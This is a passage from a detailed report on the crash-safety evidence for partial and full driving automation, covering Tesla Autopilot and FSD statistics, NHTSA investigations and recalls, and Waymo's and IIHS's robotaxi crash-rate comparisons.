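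NTSB also recommended measures that depend less on the driver's attention. It wants Ford to require AEB whenever BlueCruise is on and to limit speeding, and it wants federal guidelines to cap speeds for partial automation based on what the systems can handle. The federal AEB standard would help with stationary cars at night, but at the speeds in these crashes it would require the car only to brake, not to avoid the collision.

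Ford plans to launch a Level 3 system in 2028, ArcaMax reports. Drivers would no longer have to keep watch while the car drives, which people do badly, but when the system prompted them to take over, they would know less about the traffic around them than if they had been watching.

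## Tesla Autopilot: the company's crash figures and the federal investigation

The BMW, Nissan and PARTS studies lacked data on whether partial automation was on when a car crashed. Tesla's cars transmit that information, and since 2018 the company has used it to publish crash rates with and without Autopilot. These figures make the system look remarkably safe. NHTSA reviewed hundreds of Autopilot crashes individually and concluded that the system had a safety defect. Tesla's figures and NHTSA's conclusion could both be right, because neither Tesla nor NHTSA measured whether Autopilot changed total harm.

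### What Autopilot did

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's version of ACC, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, unless the driver also had a separate feature for city streets. But drivers could switch Autopilot on elsewhere too.

Autopilot's steering improved quickly. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) describes tests on three hills in Virginia, where cars stop detecting the lane lines as they reach the top. A 2016 Model S stayed in its lane in 5 of 18 runs and swerved left and right as it tried to locate the center of the lane. A 2018 Model 3 with newer software stayed in its lane in 17 of 18.

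### One crash in 6.36 million miles

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. The company also said drivers using Autopilot were about nine times less likely to crash than the American average, but InsideEVs noted that the figures had declined for three quarters in a row.

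Tesla counts a crash only if an airbag or another active restraint deployed. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) quotes the company's estimate that this includes nearly any crash at about 12 mph or above. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact, even if the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

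This definition leaves out most crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021, so a benchmark of all police-reported crashes would include more than five times as many as one limited to airbag crashes. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to report one. Electrek (2025) pointed out that Tesla doesn't publish the number of crashes or miles, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error.

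Comparing Tesla's own figures with and without Autopilot avoids the problem of mismatched definitions, but the two sets of miles are still driven on different mixes of roads. Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver's crash rate is 20 per 100 million miles on motorways and 60 on other roads, and that the system has no effect. If motorways make up 90% of the miles with the system on and 30% of the miles with it off, the overall rate would be 24 crashes per 100 million miles with it on and 48 with it off.

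| Same driver | Calculation | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| System on | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 | 24 |
| System off | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60 | 48 |

The driver seems to crash half as often with the system on, but only because motorways are safer. If the system made every mile 20% more dangerous, the crash rate with it on would be 28.8, still 40% below the rate with it off.

### Goodall's correction

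Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, tried to remove this distortion from Tesla's reports for July 2018 to March 2021. The analysis compared driving with Autopilot to driving with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, so both groups had emergency braking. Averaged over the 11 quarters, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower.

Tesla did not publish what kinds of roads people drove on with and without Autopilot, so Goodall first estimated this from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as motorways, made up 93% of the miles driven with Autopilot and 30% of the miles driven without it.

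Next, Goodall needed to know how much safer motorways are. A national study had recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After weighting for age, it had 386 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on motorways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as many. If *m* is the crash rate on motorways and *p* is the share of miles driven there, the overall rate is:

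**Overall rate = m × [p + 2.01 × (1 − p)]**

In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's rate with Autopilot was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. With *p*, the motorway share of Autopilot miles, at 0.93, this gives rates of 22.3 on motorways and 44.9 on other roads. Goodall reweighted these rates to match the national study, in which 28% of miles were on motorways: 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The rate without Autopilot changed only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those miles already resembled the national mix. The adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage for that quarter from 51% to 22%.

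The last step, adjusting for driver age, raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. In a 2018 survey, fewer than 1% of Tesla owners were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average.

| Average of 11 quarters, crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Active safety features only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla published them | 27.6 | 48.7 | −43% |
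| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | −10% |
| Adjusted for road type and age | about 49 | about 55 | −10% |

The age adjustment does not change the gap between the columns, because Goodall had no separate age data for drivers using Autopilot. It matters for comparisons with the general public, but Goodall declined to make them because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

The remaining 10% is not a reliable estimate of Autopilot's effect. Goodall's quarterly figures show an average advantage of 2% through 2019 and 19% from 2020 onward. Autopilot may have improved, or people may have changed where they used it, which the figures would miss because Goodall had to apply road shares from early 2018 to every quarter. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the motorway, so some of the riskiest moments count as manual driving. Bad weather may have a similar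 effect if drivers cannot use the system in rain or snow.

The choice of crashes for comparing the roads matters even more. Goodall chose severe and police-reportable crashes as the closest match to Tesla's definition, but they were about 14 times as frequent as the crashes Tesla counted without Autopilot, so many were probably milder. Using only the severe ones would leave Autopilot with an advantage of about 15%. Airbag crashes were slightly more common on motorways (29 per 100 million miles) than elsewhere (26), so using only those would not reduce the 43%. But the national study covered only about 34 million miles, so those airbag rates come from roughly nine crashes, far too few to compare the roads.

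It is therefore much clearer that a correction is needed than how large it should be. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, have since used police reports from four states to calculate separate crash rates for motorways and surface streets, by severity. Similar figures could support a better correction if Tesla released its mileage by road type.

### Insurance claims before and after Autopilot

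HLDI's analysis of Model S insurance claims, which IIHS summarized in 2018, did not depend on Tesla's definition of a crash. HLDI compared claims for 2014–16 cars that had Tesla's first set of driver assistance sensors with claims for 2012–14 cars without them. It also compared claims for the cars with sensors before and after October 2015, when Tesla enabled Autopilot through a software update.

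| Type of claim | Cars with the sensors, compared with older cars | Cars with the sensors, after Tesla enabled Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | −11% | No change |
| Injuries to people outside the car | −21% | No change |
| Damage to the insured car (collision) | No significant change | −13% |
| Occupants' injuries, medical payments cover | +29% | No change |
| Occupants' injuries, no-fault cover | +39% | No change |

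In the first comparison, harm appears to have moved from people outside the car to those inside it. Enabling Autopilot did not change occupants' claims, so there is no sign that it caused them to rise. HLDI could not explain the rise, and the newer cars may have differed from the older ones in other ways.

The 13% fall in collision claims is the best result for Autopilot in any insurance data, but it's suspiciously large. Interstates account for only about a tenth of American crashes, so a system used mainly on motorways would be unlikely to prevent 13% of all collision claims even if it worked perfectly there. The same update added automatic parking, which could have prevented some minor scrapes. Tesla had also turned on AEB partway through the nine months that HLDI used as the "before" period. If Autopilot had prevented many rear-end crashes, claims for damage to other people's property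 should have fallen too.

HLDI did not know which owners had paid for Autopilot or whether it was on during any crash. Its result is consistent with a modest benefit, perhaps in crashes that damaged only the Tesla, and gives no evidence that Autopilot increased claims overall.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. It upgraded the case to EA22-002 in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes reported through August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

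NHTSA set aside 489 of the 956 crashes it reviewed. Another vehicle was at fault in 165, the data were inadequate in 131, and 81 were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully on. A test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's later system, was involved in 75, and 37 fell into other categories. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, divides the remaining 467 crashes into three patterns.

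| Pattern | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver canceled Autosteer without realizing it, and the Tesla left the road | 111 | 0 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of these crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 10 seconds or more in 19. It was visible for less than two seconds in eight. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

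A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows how Autopilot could make a steering error worse. The system had been on for nearly 19 minutes when the Model X steered into the paved area between the road and an exit ramp. Because the car was no longer following another vehicle, the cruise control, set to 75 mph, accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph before the car hit a barrier. The car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as summarized by IIHS.

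Fatal crashes continued after Tesla improved its hardware. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path in Florida, in the first fatal American crash of a Tesla using the system. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, also killing someone. NHTSA found cases of drivers responding late or not at all with every version of Tesla's hardware. It did not publish crash rates by version, so later versions may still have crashed less often.

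The crashes in which drivers canceled Autosteer had a different cause. A firm enough pull on the wheel switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined most closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Confusion over who is steering cannot happen in a car that never steers itself.

### A weak check on a permissive system

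NHTSA attributed the crashes to Tesla's combination of strong, easily activated automation and weak checks on the driver. The drivers had generally satisfied Tesla's attention monitoring but still failed to respond. The agency compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Unlike the other systems it tested, Autopilot did not let drivers share the steering. NHTSA thought this could discourage them from taking part in the driving, and IIHS's survey of owners suggested the same.

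It also criticized the name, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, while rivals use words such as "assist". A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office cites a California judge's December 2025 ruling that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively.

The investigation provides strong evidence that Autopilot introduced new ways to crash. The timing of the steering overrides is hard to explain otherwise, and the long periods in which hazards were visible suggest that many drivers had stopped supervising. But NHTSA compared these drivers with an attentive driver, and people driving without Autopilot are often distracted too. The agency also looked only at crashes that happened, so its count of 467 crashes would be the same however many others Autopilot had prevented.

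NHTSA wrote that gaps in Tesla's data left Autopilot's actual crash rate uncertain, and it did not claim that the system had increased crashes overall. It also declined to compare companies by their number of reports. Foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes resulting from the design were enough for a defect finding.

### The recall and the inquiry into its remedy

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars that had Autosteer. It acknowledged in the filing that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but stressed that the driver is responsible for the car at all times. Tesla wrote that it was recalling the cars to resolve NHTSA's investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA nevertheless described its own findings as aligned with Tesla's conclusion.

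The remedy was a software update that enlarged the attention alerts, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and made the checks stricter near traffic controls on ordinary roads. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week, rather than just for the rest of the trip, as before. With an optional setting turned on, overriding the automatic steering would also cancel cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

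NHTSA doubted that the recall remedy was enough. On the day it closed the first investigation, it opened another into the remedy, after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries or deaths in those crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, divides them into nine frontal crashes, six involving loss of grip and five involving unnoticed overrides, so all three patterns had continued after the update.

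The agency's test center covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The test did not measure how well the update works when the camera can see the driver. NHTSA also objected that the setting meant to prevent unnoticed overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and that drivers could change it while driving. The agency asked why the recall did not include updates that Tesla had released separately to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes.

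Twenty crashes in about four months may not show an improvement over the 216 crashes from the year to August 2023 that NHTSA had put into the same three patterns. The later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the update, which Tesla installed gradually. It is also unclear how complete Tesla's reports are. CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems* describes a separate inquiry into late filings.

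The inquiry into the remedy appears still open. CBT News listed Autopilot among NHTSA's continuing investigations of Tesla in October 2025, and the agency had published no closing document by early December 2026. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot on and off since January 2021, including weekly totals for cars with and without the update. With those figures, the agency could calculate whether crashes per Autopilot mile fell after the recall. It would also need to know which roads the miles were on to compare Autopilot with manual driving.

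## Tesla Full Self-Driving: more capability, more kinds of road

Autopilot held a lane and kept its distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla has developed since 2020, also responds to traffic lights, turns at intersections, goes around roundabouts and follows a whole route. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, FSD "can drive your Tesla vehicle almost anywhere". The version customers use is still a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise.

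Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies the company prepared to win approval in Europe, describes the system. Eight cameras feed a neural network, a program that learned to drive by imitating people instead of following rules engineers wrote. Between January and October 2025, North American customers drove 1.9 billion miles with FSD in cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer. About 37% of those miles were on roads other than motorways, up from 32% in the same months of 2024.

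A system that drives in more places may remove its predecessor's failures, keep them, or have new ones. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation is little help in determining which happened with FSD, because the agency set aside the 75 crashes involving a test version of it. NHTSA has since opened separate investigations into FSD's behavior in poor visibility and its violations of traffic law.

### When the cameras can't see

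NHTSA opened the visibility investigation in October 2024 because of four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, glare, airborne dust or similar obstructions impaired the cameras, and FSD either did not recognize the problem or warned the driver just before impact. In some of these crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

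FSD therefore still has at least part of an old failure, since in every fatal Autopilot crash that NHTSA classified, the Tesla hit something in its path. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA raised the additional concern that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to intervene.

Tesla argues that FSD drivers stay attentive because only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came shortly after an attention warning. This is weak evidence, since the Autopilot drivers in IIHS's study learned to satisfy the steering sensor while looking away more often. FSD also uses a cabin camera, which should be harder to satisfy without watching the road, but Ford's camera classified both BlueCruise drivers as attentive just before their fatal crashes.

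Glare and fog affect cameras much more than radar, which Tesla began dropping in 2021. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". But radar would not necessarily have prevented these crashes, because the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia had it and still hit stationary cars.

Software updates may fix some of the problem. Tesla began work on better detection of impaired cameras on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update.

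There may have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in how it stored and labeled data kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to underreporting. In a separate inquiry into late crash reports, Tesla said that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault (NHTSA, 2025).

NHTSA upgraded the visibility case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that this stage typically precedes a recall. But in July the agency was still requesting basic information, including monthly mileage by driving mode. Without that mileage, nine crashes are not enough to tell whether FSD handles glare better or worse than people, who also crash when they cannot see.

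A 2024 crash near Seattle involving FSD killed a motorcyclist, according to CBS News. One crash is not enough to calculate a rate, but it shows that the familiar danger to motorcyclists also remains.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The second investigation concerns failures that come with city driving. NHTSA opened it on October 7, 2025, and it covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. None of the crashes was fatal.

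In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car had first stopped completely. Other reports describe Teslas turning into oncoming lanes, crossing double yellow lines, or going straight from a lane marked for turns.

In many of the frontal Autopilot crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard. In these FSD failures, the danger may begin with the car's own sudden maneuver. If two cars approach each other at 40 mph each, the gap between them closes by 117 feet per second, so it shrinks by 176 feet if a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a swerve into the oncoming lane. Closer attention would help less in this case than with a hazard that was visible for a long time, and NHTSA is examining whether drivers have enough warning to intervene at all.

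Drivers may also be less prepared to intervene because FSD usually handles these situations correctly. Drivers using basic Autopilot expected to brake for every red light because the system left traffic lights to them, whereas FSD drivers have watched the car stop correctly many times.

Tesla's European tests give some idea of how often a supervisor has to step in. Between June and November 2025, trained drivers repeatedly used FSD on fixed routes in six cities, and intervened when they thought it necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation.

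| Situation in the European tests | Times tested | Driver interventions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 1 in 40 |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 1 in 14 |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 1 in 94 |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 1 in 295 |

Tesla classified none of these interventions as safety-critical. It also chose difficult routes and had not trained FSD on them, so the rates may be worse than in ordinary American driving. But the supervisor still intervened regularly.

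Updates can remove particular faults. Several red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there. But by December 3, 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62, and reports from Tesla and the press had risen from 14 to 18, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Publicity about the investigation may have prompted some of the new complaints. In the same letter, NHTSA asked whether Tesla planned a recall for any changes it was making, and requested the miles driven with FSD on and off.

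FSD can be on during a crash without causing it. In 2026 a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies a driving assistance system had been on. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Police charged the driver with manslaughter in July.

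### Tesla's crash figures by type of road

Tesla advertises that cars using FSD have seven times fewer major collisions, meaning crashes in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports that Tesla counted 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles with FSD, or one per 5.1 million miles, and estimated the American average at one per 699,000. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports a later update of 830 collisions in 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million.

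The American average is a poor benchmark for Tesla's figures. Tesla says it used a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed, and counted every vehicle involved. Many of those vehicles would not have deployed an airbag, so the average and Tesla's own figures define a crash differently, as with the Autopilot figures. The federal data also didn't suitably separate motorways from other roads. Tesla estimated the split from its own manually driven cars, so the separate American averages for the two kinds of road are not independent of Tesla's data.

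The European filing makes a much better comparison, between cars using FSD and manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as AEB, and it separates four types of road. Tesla applies the same five-second rule as for Autopilot.

| Major collisions per million miles, January to October 2025 | FSD | Manually driven | Difference (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% (−54% to −34%) |
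| Arterial roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% (−78% to −55%) |
| Urban collector streets | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% (−57% to −41%) |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% (−55% to −21%) |

With all roads combined, the FSD rate is 61% lower than the manual rate, partly because people use FSD more on motorways. At the manual rate for each type of road, the FSD miles would have produced about 752 major collisions, but there were 382, or 49% fewer. The advertised sevenfold advantage therefore falls to about 2.5 times when FSD is compared with other Teslas, and to about two times after also adjusting for the type of road. That is still a large difference, and unlike Goodall's correction for Autopilot, this adjustment does not rely on outside estimates of where people drove.

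The two groups of vehicles are only partly alike. All the FSD cars had Hardware 4. The manually driven group covered about 25 billion miles in ten months, close to Tesla's estimate for its whole manually driven American fleet, so that group must include many older cars, as well as drivers who never use FSD.

Tesla's study of lane changes compared more closely matched groups, because it included only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On motorways, Tesla recorded eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million without it, so the rate was 99% lower with FSD. But drivers may have made the awkward lane changes themselves, and Tesla does not explain how it classified lane changes in which the driver took over partway.

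Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Its owner's manual warns that rain, fog and direct sun can degrade the system, which gives drivers a reason to take over on riskier trips. If such conditions tripled the crash rate, they would have to make up nearly half of all manual miles and none of the FSD miles to produce the whole 49% gap. That seems unlikely, so FSD with a supervising driver probably prevents some crashes. Differences between the cars and drivers could still account for a good part of the gap.

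The figures would also miss many crashes that kill or injure pedestrians, which matters on city streets. A crash without an airbag deployment counts as even minor only if the car's speed changes by at least 5 mph within 150 milliseconds. A two-ton car that hits a 180-pound pedestrian at 40 mph loses less than 2 mph from the impact itself. Collisions severe enough to count seem to be less frequent with FSD on every type of road, so there is no sign that harm moved from motorways to streets. But the data cannot show whether it moved from people in cars to pedestrians.

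Near misses, measured here by automatic emergency braking (AEB) activations, are not a reliable substitute for crash counts. On local streets, AEB activated 84% less often per mile with FSD than in manually driven cars, but major collisions were only 40% less frequent. On motorways, the reduction was smaller for AEB activations (73%) but larger for major collisions (45%).

Independent experts criticized the figures Tesla published in November 2025, before the European filing. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called them "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis". Goodall told The Verge that FSD seemed on the surface to perform fairly well, but put very little faith in the numbers because of what Goodall called Tesla's past deceptions.

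Tesla says that the most direct comparison is with its own manually driven cars, and that the American average is only supporting evidence. The data by road type strengthen this defense. Tesla also reports that it spent several months auditing the collision data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which checked whether FSD had been on and removed duplicate crashes. Such an audit can catch false or missing records, but it cannot make the drivers and conditions comparable.

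### Do newer versions crash less?

Tesla does not break down its crashes by software version, so the best evidence comes from comparing years. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of major collisions with FSD fell by 43% on urban collector streets, a statistically significant change. It also fell by about 40% on arterial roads and 43% on local streets, and rose by 17% on motorways, but none of these three changes was significant. Minor collisions fell by a statistically significant 40% or more on all three types of road other than motorways.

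At the 2024 rate for each type of road, drivers using FSD would have had about 539 major collisions in 2025. They had 382, or 29% fewer. Over the same period, rates for manually driven Teslas with active safety features barely changed on most roads. Tesla released version 13, a major update, at the end of 2024, so better software is a plausible cause. But FSD mileage also grew more than fourfold, and new users may have driven differently or used it in easier conditions.

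The improvement on local streets was also uneven. Cars using FSD had 34 major collisions there in the first nine months of 2025, or 0.49 per million miles. In October they had 15, or 1.16 per million, slightly above the manual rate for that month. Tesla was moving from version 13 to version 14 around then. Fifteen collisions are too few to show that the new version caused the increase, which could be chance, but an annual average could hide a temporary rise after an update.

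The improvement is harder to see over a longer period. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) reported a Tesla figure of 0.31 accidents per million miles with FSD on non-motorway roads. The corresponding rate for major collisions in 2025 was 0.34. The two figures may be based on different definitions, and early users may have been unusually careful. People may also supervise the system less closely as it improves, as Bainbridge's argument predicts, which would offset some of the gain from better software.

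### Robotaxis with and without a monitor

In June 2025 Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with about a dozen Model Ys, each carrying a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service there with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

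The crash rate for supervised FSD does not measure how safe Tesla's robotaxis are, because it depends partly on drivers catching the system's failures, and a Cybercab has no driver. The robotaxis may also have better software than customers' cars, and Tesla can restrict where they go. Measuring the effect of removing the driver would require crash and mileage data for the robotaxis themselves, with monitored and unmonitored driving counted separately. Tesla has to report the crashes under the Standing General Order but does not publish its driverless miles, so the reports alone do not give a crash rate.

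Even a perfect record would mean little at first. If a fleet has had no major collisions, the highest rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

**Highest likely rate = 3 ÷ miles driven**

Manually driven Teslas have 0.76 major collisions per million miles on urban collector streets. To show that robotaxis have fewer, the fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.76 = 3.9 million miles there without a major collision. A dozen cars each driving 100 miles a day would take nine years to cover that distance, while 1,000 cars would take about 40 days. Any collision would increase the distance needed, and showing that robotaxis have fewer deaths would take far longer because fatal crashes are rare.

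Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, some of which assume that a car has controls for a driver. On the day commercial service began, NHTSA opened a query into how Tesla had certified the Cybercab. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine Tesla's technical data and how far the certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. The query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and is not a finding that the car is unsafe or breaks the rules.

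NHTSA is also deciding whether to investigate a petitioner's allegation that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), dated October 9, lists four reported incidents and no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars have been putting children at greater risk, but that risk would not show up in crash counts until a car hit someone.

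## Waymo: crash rates without a human driver

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Remote staff can advise a car in an unusual situation, but nobody is standing by to brake or steer. Its crash rate therefore measures the automated system itself, unlike the rate for supervised FSD.

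Waymo's own regularly updated analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It shows 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity. Researchers at IIHS used a different method on an earlier, smaller set of crashes and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police.

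### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it must file under the Standing General Order. The human crash counts come from police records, and the human mileage comes from state traffic data for the same counties. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper by Waymo's researchers on the first 56.7 million miles.

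The two sources define a crash very differently. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Few of those would appear in police records. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. It counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, regardless of fault.

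Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data do not count such vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but it could hide some harm shifted to other road users. If a Waymo car stopped suddenly and two other cars hit each other while avoiding it, Waymo would not count the crash.

The human rate also has to count crashed cars rather than crashes, because Waymo's record counts each Waymo car that crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving but two crashed cars, or one per 100 miles. Nationally, counting cars raises the police-reported rate for 2022 from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed cars per million miles.

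Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that Blincoe and colleagues estimate are never reported to police. If Waymo does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate is about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and using it would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those comparisons should, if anything, favor human drivers.

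The human benchmark excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a separate comparison. Freeways are safer than other roads, so including them would lower the human crash rate and understate Waymo's advantage on the streets where its cars drive.

Streets within a city also differ in risk, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive:

**Human benchmark = Σ (wⱼ × bⱼ)**

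Here *w* is the share of Waymo's miles driven in small area *j*, and *b* is the human crash rate there. In a hypothetical city, human drivers crash six times per million miles in the center and twice per million in the suburbs. They do a quarter of their driving in the center, so their average crash rate is three per million miles. The benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the center should be five. If the fleet crashes four times per million miles, its rate is 33% above the city average but 20% below that of human drivers in the same places.

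The weighting does not cover time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the traffic data are annual averages.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
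| Airbag deployed in the car counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58, a reduction of about 95%. Three crashes are too few to measure that reduction precisely, and anything from about 85% to 99% would fit the data.

Waymo does not separate its results by software version, but comparing its older and newer crash counts suggests improvement. In an example on statistical significance, Waymo reports 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By June 2026 the total had reached about 80 airbag crashes, so about 46 occurred in the later 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved while the human benchmark hardly changed. Better software is a plausible cause, but changes in where the cars drove or which crashes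 Waymo counts could also have contributed.

### Which crashes would a person have reported?

IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem differently in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 reports of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, filed by Waymo, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, Amazon's Zoox and others. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter of these, for example because a person was driving or the reported crash was a parking gate touching the car, and kept 736.

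They then read the companies' description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. A simple rule based on towing would have worked badly, because companies often collect a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in the federal reports after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was towed.

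Teoh and colleagues judged 80 of the 736 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, together 22% of the total. Waymo cars operating without a human driver had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%.

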